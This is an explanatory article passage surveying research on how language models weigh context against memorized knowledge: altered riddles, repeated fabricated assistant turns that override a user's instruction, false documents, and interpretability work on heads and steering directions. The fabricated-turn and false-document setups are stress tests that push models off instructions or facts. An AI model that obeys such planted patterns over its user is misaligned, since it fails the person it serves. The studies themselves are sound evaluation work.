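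In June 2026 the team reported results for nine models, which answered each riddle ten times with their reasoning modes off. The models had to give one answer and explain it in one sentence. On average they got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the look-alikes. A group of 100 adults, who each answered six questions, got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the look-alikes.

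The team also gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest. The last column shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost word for word.

| | Genuine riddles | Look-alikes | Riddles completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
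| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The comparison with people is fairer for the look-alikes than for the genuine riddles. The team excluded a person's answer if they already knew the riddle, but many of the riddles were evidently in the models' training data. The scoring was also lenient, accepting inventive answers to look-alikes if they made sense. An answer that named the cowboy's horse Sunday could therefore still get credit, as long as it had him leave on Monday.

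Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same share of riddles from memory, but Gemini did far better on altered versions of the riddles. So a model can have memorized a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly.

### Typing errors and habits of reasoning

A model might treat the altered word as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant to ask. This is probably not the main explanation, because Yan and colleagues' instruction reduced the average drop only from 52 points to 47. It may explain part of the drop in some models, since o1 gained 11 points with the instruction. The results don't rule out a more automatic correction, which would be a form of continuing, in which the familiar wording outweighs the changed word and the model never treats the problem as different.

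Riddle-like wording may instead trigger a general habit of looking for a trick, without the model recalling any particular answer. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to look-alikes used inventive reasoning where a literal reading was enough. That fits a general habit, but it also fits recall, because the remembered answers are mostly inventive too.

The memory test helps separate the two explanations. When a model's completion of a riddle was closer to the original by one standard deviation, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the look-alike were 24% lower. A habit that applied equally to everything resembling a riddle would not produce this difference between individual riddles. Recall therefore seems to contribute, although the best-known riddles may also have the most riddle-like wording, which would trigger the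 habit most strongly.

These tests cover models up to spring 2026. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), published in November, includes the newer GPT-6.1, which solved 74.8% of a shared set of 255 puzzles, more than any of the other eight models. But its puzzles are genuine and some are very hard, so a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model recalled the solution to a different puzzle.

### When a pattern in the context wins

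Models can also follow the context when they shouldn't. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave models worked examples with wrong labels, which made them more likely to give wrong labels themselves. The paper suggests that models may have the right answer available and still imitate the wrong ones. Correct examples can mislead models too. In Repetitive Algebra, a task from *Inverse Scaling*, most of the solved problems in the prompt had the same answer as the final question, but the last solved problem had a different one, and larger models tended to do worse.

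*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, May 2026) measures how much repetition it takes to override an instruction. In one test, the user asks the model to answer "USA" to every question in the conversation. The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 question-and-answer turns in which the assistant replies "EU", as if the model had written those replies itself. Finally, they ask a new question, and the model writes its own answer.

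The 13 models followed the instruction 27% of the time across five pairs of fixed answers and all the conversation lengths. Llama 3.3 70B followed it 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. Scores on general ability tests didn't predict these results. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for Llama's success, though they suggest that Meta's training may have emphasized following instructions more.

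A model that writes "EU" here is pointing, most likely through induction heads, although the experiment didn't look inside the models. But "USA" is also in the context, so the conflict is between two parts of the context, and the weights contribute the tendency to obey instructions. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), an October study of how one later sentence can change the effect of an instruction, distinguishes its test from conflicts with memory for the same reason.

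Training can also make one of the two answers more likely. When the instruction asked for "The earth is round" and the inserted replies said it was flat, models followed the instruction 33% of the time. When the instruction asked for the flat-earth sentence and the replies said the earth was round, they followed it 23% of the time. Swapping the sentences would have made no difference if only the pattern and the instruction mattered. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed instructions to write something true or in keeping with its training 87% of the time, and instructions to write the opposite 6% of the time.

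Models resisted the pattern better when the answers varied. In another set of tests, they followed the instruction 43% of the time when, for example, the user asked for translations into Russian but the inserted replies were translations into French. Camassa and Shiller ran two more tests on three models to find out why. Models that had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" did about as badly as those with fixed answers, although they had to read the question. Models that had to write a few sentences on a fixed topic, whatever the question was, did at least as well as models given the translation task. So the improvement came from variety in the replies, which leaves fewer exact repeats to copy.

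Reasoning before answering also helped. With fixed answers, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 70B's from 2% to 68%. Even so, Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then wrote the one from the pattern.

The setting is artificial, and following the pattern can be reasonable. The user in these conversations never objects to "EU", so a model could infer that the user has accepted the change.

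### Repetition loops

A model can also create the pattern itself. If it happens to write the same sentence twice, induction heads promote a third copy, and each new copy adds another match.

The rule for induction heads shows how this could build up. Suppose a phrase of ten tokens has already appeared $m$ times in a text with 500 other tokens. As in the earlier "Dursley" example, let each matching position have a score of 4 and every other position a score of 0. The share of the head's attention that falls on the matching positions is

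$$\frac{m\,e^4}{m\,e^4 + 9m + 500}$$

This is about 10% after one copy, 33% after five and 62% after twenty, and it approaches 86% with more copies. Each repeat therefore strengthens the pull toward another, although other heads and the MLPs in a real model may counteract it.

Whether the repetition continues also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it samples from the model's probabilities and each token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 90%, the model repeats the whole phrase only about 35% of the time. At 99%, it does so about 90% of the time. If the program always picks the most probable token, the repetition cannot stop as long as the repeated token ranks first at every step.

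*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tackles verbatim loops when the program picks a token, without changing the weights. The hard part of any such method is telling a loop from wanted repetition. A rule that penalised every token that extended an earlier match would also damage a quotation or the chorus of a song.

### How well known the fact is

We can predict fairly well whether a model will follow a false document about a simple fact from how well known the fact is and what the prompt asks for. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested both factors in May with five models and 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, such as who directed a certain film. Each question came with one sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer.

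In one test, the model was given only the false sentence and the question. In another, it first answered the question from memory, and that answer stayed in the conversation when the user presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a smaller test with 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third whose subjects had the most.

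| Model | False sentence only | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. The context contained the same false sentence in both cases, so Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini evidently still had the remembered answer available when they followed the document.

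To measure the effect of fame, Jeripity Venkata fitted this equation to the answers that models gave after committing themselves:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b\,\log(\text{page views} + 1)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of switching to the false answer. The slope $b$ was between −0.38 and −0.50 for all five models, though Gemini's result depended on how the analysis treated unclear answers. For Llama $b$ was −0.445, so ten times as many page views cut the odds of switching by about 64%. That would lower an 85% chance of switching to about 66%.

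Part of this effect may come from questions that the models couldn't answer from memory. With no document, they got only 40% to 62% right. The weights may hold no firm answer about an obscure film, in which case it makes sense to accept the document's.

The test with an earlier answer also doesn't cleanly separate context from memory, because once the model has answered, the remembered name is in the context too and the model can copy it from there. DeepSeek gave the false answer less often after it had already answered (53% overall) than when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge (71%), which suggests that a written answer influences a model more than a stored one. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies after it had answered gave neither name, so it didn't always keep its original answer. Telling GPT-5.5 in the same message what it had said before had little effect, and it still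 gave the false answer 98.2% of the time.

The style of the document also matters. Jeripity Venkata points to two earlier studies with opposite results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. *Rewired or Gated?* (September 2026) found both effects in the same models. In three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions rejected short, unsupported false statements more often than the versions without that training, but they still accepted the same false claim when a coherent passage made it.

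### Familiar names in a longer text

In real documents, a model usually has to combine several facts instead of repeating one. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order.

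All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made nearly 1.8 times as many mistakes. Every model's accuracy fell further, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers. A version of OLMo-3-7B trained to reason at length before answering got more questions right than the ordinary version, but its accuracy fell more when the names were invented.

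Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers on the reasoning questions matched the answer for the real article. This suggests that few of these errors came from models recalling the real answer when they should have used the text.

Recall was common on the altered puzzles because an altered riddle keeps almost all of the original wording, which prompts the model to recall the old answer. Replacing every name in a text about the Apollo programme removes most of what would prompt it to recall the real facts. The check also can't detect recall that helps. The remembered answer is correct for the real articles, so some of the higher scores there may still come from memory. Alternatively, invented names may be harder to track, because they often break into more tokens and the model has learned nothing about them.

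Results from texts with only some of the names and numbers replaced support the idea that leftover cues reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of invented items rose toward 50%, then partly recovered as the share rose further. If unfamiliar names were the only problem, the fully invented texts should have been the hardest. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between the partly changed texts and what the model learned in training about the familiar people and places still in them.

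## What decides between context and memory inside the model

Unlike a Copy-Paste model, an ordinary transformer has no explicit gate for copying, though training could have produced an equivalent. Some models can follow either a false document or their own knowledge, depending on the instructions, so some mechanism must determine which they use. It could be a single control signal, a sum of contributions from many parts of the model, or a later stage that overrides an earlier default. Researchers have looked for this mechanism mostly in small open models, using short false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London."

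### Context heads and memory heads

In the simple picture of 2023 and 2024, some attention heads promote the answer in the context, others promote the remembered one, and the model outputs the answer with the stronger support. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, wrote nearly 63,000 prompts that each gave a wrong capital for a country and then asked for the capital. They used direct logit attribution to measure how strongly each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B promoted one city over the other. They then multiplied the value vectors of a single head by a constant.

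The largest effect came from a head in layer 15 that promoted the remembered capital. When its values were multiplied by −0.7, the model answered with the city from the prompt 86% of the time, up from 26%, and with the remembered capital 4% of the time, down from 43%. A negative factor reverses the head's effect, so it lowers the logits it used to raise. Amplifying the same head raised remembered answers only to 50%, perhaps because recall also depends on the MLPs.

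This head probably helps Pythia recall places, so reversing it damages that one kind of recall. It does not seem to represent a general preference for memory. Its weights mostly promote geographical words, and the same scaling failed on facts about other subjects, such as which company developed a processor, where it made both the remembered answer and the one in the prompt rarer.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) found context heads and memory heads in the later layers of several models. Removing context heads raised the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads raised the use of context by 38.5%.

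### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the conflict takes a different form. The short version of the prompt contained one false sentence, and the long version contained a persuasive paragraph supporting the same false claim. They switched off parts of Gemma-2b one at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

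Two of the four heads with the largest effects in the short version had the opposite effect in the long one. One of them shifted the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 in one direction with the sentence and by 0.17 in the other with the paragraph. Whole attention and MLP blocks were just as inconsistent. Removing almost any block made the right capital less likely when the prompt contained no false claim, but more likely when it contained the persuasive paragraph. Only six of the 26 attention blocks and one of the 26 MLP blocks had the same effect in all conditions.

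The effect of removing several heads together also wasn't the sum of their separate effects. With the persuasive paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the head with the largest separate effect raised it to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it to only 14%, although each of the ten had increased the probability when Li and colleagues removed it alone. A later head takes the output of earlier layers as input, so removing an earlier head can change what the later one does.

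They show how this could happen in a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The model learns to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a cue word, and also to recall a stored fact about a subject after the same cue. The second head can learn both tasks. It attends to the token after the earlier cue with a score of $C_1$ and to the subject with a score of $C_2$. It copies the first token with strength $C_3$ and converts the subject into its stored answer with strength $C_4$. When a prompt contains both, the model recalls the fact if

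$$e^{C_2}\,C_4 > e^{C_1}\,C_3$$

Suppose the attention scores are 3 for the token after the cue and 2 for the subject, the copying strength is 1, and the recall strength is 2. Copying then comes to 1 × e³ ≈ 20.1 and recall to 2 × e² ≈ 14.8, so the model copies. If more training on the fact raises the recall strength to 3, recall rises to 22.2 and the model gives the learned fact instead.

In this model, the second head needs the first to copy but not to recall the fact, so removing only the first head stops copying and preserves recall. A researcher who had labelled both as context heads would remove both, and the model would lose recall too.

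To avoid this, Li and colleagues run the model twice, recording the outputs of a few heads in a normal first run and adding scaled versions of them in the second. They use only heads whose effect is consistent across the different kinds of conflict. With heads chosen from four examples about capitals, Gemma-2b's accuracy against persuasive paragraphs rose from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six subjects that included sports, books and companies. The same method with only one run reached 52.7%. So some heads have fairly stable roles, although the labels "context" and "memory" don't hold for many others.

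### Parts that hold copying back

A model can also favour the remembered answer by making the one in the context less likely. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases. Two heads, in the last two of its 12 layers, accounted for about 70% of the contributions against the false answer. Both attended to "Google", as did the heads that promoted it, but they lowered its logit without specifically raising the logit of "Apple".

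McDougall and colleagues had described these two as copy-suppression heads in 2023, and they are also the two that work against copying in the Mary and John circuit. Lowering the logit of "Google" helps every other token equally, so the remembered answer, "Apple", comes out on top only if the rest of the model has already ranked it above everything except "Google".

When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, true answers rose to about 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised true answers from 30% to about 50%. GPT-2 nearly always copies in this task, so its two heads change few answers in normal use, but strengthening them can change many.

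Entropy neurons may also limit copying. They are a small group of MLP neurons whose output lies mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores. They barely change how the model ranks possible next tokens, but they affect how evenly it spreads probability among them, because the final rescaling shrinks the whole vector when they make it longer. Earlier research found that induction heads influence these neurons, which suggested a link with copying.

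Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fixed the entropy neurons in the last layer at their average values and checked whether each answer still came from the same source. The source changed in only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, it changed more often than when they fixed at least 98 of 100 random sets of neurons, so the effect is probably real but very small. The small size is unsurprising, since rescaling all the logits equally can't change which one is highest.

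Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but they give little evidence that these neurons stop the context from overriding memory. When the neurons' values were replaced in Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source switched to the word in the context. Only 0.5% of the answers from memory did, fewer than the 0.9% average for random sets of neurons. Mistral-7B was the only one of the five models in which most switches were from memory to context. The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting the neurons to unusually high values in Llama changed the source of 99.5% of answers, which may mean that the model had stopped working normally.

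### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani and colleagues looked for a broader signal that covers many kinds of facts. They collected 7,642 examples from 27 relations, such as a place's continent or a person's place of death. They paired each fact with two short sentences containing the same false answer, one relevant to the fact and one irrelevant. Elkhorn Ridge, for instance, is in Antarctica. The relevant sentence places it in the Americas "according to records", while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. Only the relevant sentence gives a model reason to copy "Americas".

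At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the model's vectors at the false answer in each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{relevant}}, \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. A positive value makes the false answer look more like it does in an irrelevant sentence, which should favour recall, while a negative value should favour copying.

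The tests used questions from two public collections, PopQA and EntityQuestions, that the models could answer from memory or from the context. To test recall, the team gave the model a confident false statement and added the vector with $\alpha = 30$. To test copying, they put the false answer in a vague sentence that models normally ignore and used $\alpha = -3$. In both tests, the question came before the context and the vector was added at the false answer. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer at the best layer.

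| Model | Recall, PopQA | Recall, EntityQuestions | Copying, PopQA | Copying, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

(The paper's text gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma2, and 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma.) Before the team added the vector, the models almost never gave the true answer after a confident false statement. Adding the vector in an early layer restored recall, while inducing copying worked best in later layers, such as layer 12 in Gemma2.

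The paper's title says that copying is easier to induce than recall, although the success rates for recall are higher. "Easier" means that copying took a tenth of the strength that recall did and worked when the team added the vector at the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token. It also raised the perplexity of the output only slightly. Recall returned only when they added the vector at the false answer, and perplexity rose sharply. At strengths of 100 in either direction, the models no longer wrote sensible text.

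The difference in strength is approximate, because the team tried only strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100. The prompt also included an instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use the model's own knowledge only if it wasn't, so the team had to override this instruction to restore recall. Yu and colleagues saw the same asymmetry without such an instruction, which suggests that the prompt isn't the whole explanation. But Li and colleagues restored most remembered answers by adjusting a few heads, so some of the difficulty may come from the steering method.

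The results for OLMo-2-1B are weak in both directions. Farahani and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may become stronger in larger models, but OLMo also comes from a different model family, and one small model isn't enough to tell whether size or family explains the weak results.

In Gemma2, adding the vector at the false answer reduced attention to that answer in later layers and increased attention to the subject, and the true answer then became more likely. Adding it at the last token made the model copy less but did not bring back the true answer. The vector may therefore change whether the model treats the false answer as relevant to the question, rather than acting directly on the choice between copying and memory. If the model stops treating "Americas" as relevant, it has nothing to copy and has to use its memory.

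### A single control direction

Minder and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case for a switch between context and memory. They trained models to follow either the context or their prior knowledge, and found one direction in one layer along which they could shift the models between the two. But these models had been trained specifically to make this choice. Even in an ordinary model, a direction that changes the answer when a researcher pushes along it may play little part in the model's normal behaviour.

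Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with statements that sounded more or less reliable. A prompt might call the grass "definitely purple" or mention "an unverified rumor" that it is purple, then ask for its colour. Models chose purple much more often after the confident version. They calculated an authority direction from the average difference between confident and doubtful prompts whose statements were true. In those prompts the context matched what the model had learned in training, so the direction could not simply reflect which of the two the model was about to follow.

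Pushing Qwen2.5-7B along this direction raised its rate of following doubtful false statements from 14% to 76%. Pushing the other way lowered the rate for confident ones from 90% to 6%. To see how much the direction matters without a push, Shih and colleagues then exchanged the model's own values along it between pairs of confident and doubtful prompts, at eight layers. With $p_H$ and $p_L$ for how often the model follows confident and doubtful statements, and arrows for the rates after an exchange, they calculated

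$$\frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

This came to 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while exchanges along random directions had almost no effect. These percentages add the effects of both exchanges, so a direction that fully controlled the difference would score 200%. On average, each exchange moved Qwen only 34% of the way, Llama 28% and OLMo 15%.

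Other directions matter too. In a test on new colour questions, the average effect of exchanging values was 33% of the gap with one direction, 69% with two and 84% with four. The extra directions were not specific to authority, because ones built from shuffled labels often did as well or better.

The direction also didn't carry over well between subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from the same kind of question scored 57% on the same measure, while one learned from the colour questions scored 9%. With questions about states and countries, a direction learned from one subject could identify confident statements in the other almost perfectly, but exchanging values along it hardly changed the answers. That test changed only one layer at a time, so it could have missed an effect spread over several layers. Still, these results fit a set of related signals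 for different subjects better than one general switch.

### Contributions that add up

Every component adds to the same logits, so the output depends on the sum of the contributions from context and memory. Repeating the false statement should therefore strengthen the context's contribution, and it did when Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) reran the capitals experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* With two copies of the statement, Pythia models of every size favoured the false capital in 85% to 97% of prompts. With one copy, the 2.8-billion-parameter model favoured it in only 29%.

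Copying can also influence the output regardless of what the sentence means. In the smallest Pythia model tested, changing "The capital of Poland is London" to "is not London" made little difference. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the same change lowered the share of prompts on which the model favoured London by 42 percentage points.

A sum explains little by itself, however, because it describes every output of a transformer. It would predict the model's choice only if each part contributed about the same amount from prompt to prompt, and Li and colleagues showed that many parts don't. The wording of the question can also change the choice. After the same kind of false statement, Qwen3-14B favoured the remembered capital 95% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", but never when it continued "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Something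 earlier in the model has to set how strongly context and memory contribute.

### An early default and a later override

A model might begin with an answer from memory or from the context by default and replace it later. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier research that supports both possibilities. One study found that models abandoned a correct remembered answer in more than 60% of cases when a passage came before the question, even if the passage was irrelevant, which suggests that the context overrides memory. Another found that MLPs can overwrite information from the context with stored knowledge.

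Ortu and colleagues found that the logits of "Google" and "Apple" both rose throughout GPT-2's layers, and "Google" moved ahead after the fifth. They didn't see the lead switch from one answer to the other, as it should if one replaced the other. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 31 models and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. But the logit lens often can't decode early layers, and the choice may begin before the lens can detect it. Farahani and colleagues had to intervene early to restore recall.

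*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) reports direct evidence of an early stage in models that accept both text and images. The researchers gave a model a false statement about, for example, a building's location, then either named the building or showed a picture of it. Gemma-3-12B answered with the country it remembered from training 2% of the time when given the name and 83% of the time when given the picture. The gap was smaller or absent for some other questions and models, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost none.

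A model normally recalls a fact partly through MLPs at the position of the name. The false statement might overwrite weak recall there, or it might stop those MLPs from retrieving the fact. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the name to the false statement, which made remembered answers much more likely. When they kept the block but replaced the MLP outputs at the name with those from a run without it, most of that increase disappeared. So attention to the false statement works mainly by suppressing recall in the MLPs.

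Blocking this attention had little effect when the building was shown in a picture. Models take more layers to identify a building from a picture than from its name, and by then the MLPs have already retrieved the fact. When the team copied the picture's vectors from a late layer back into the first layer, the models followed the false statement nearly as often as they did with a name. Here the context overrides memory early, by preventing recall rather than replacing an answer the model has already formed. This would also leave the later heads less remembered information to promote.

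Suppression at the name can happen only if the false statement comes before the name, because attention covers only earlier text. Paraselli and colleagues always put the statement first. Farahani and colleagues could steer models even when the question came before the context, so models probably have another way to choose between context and memory in that case.
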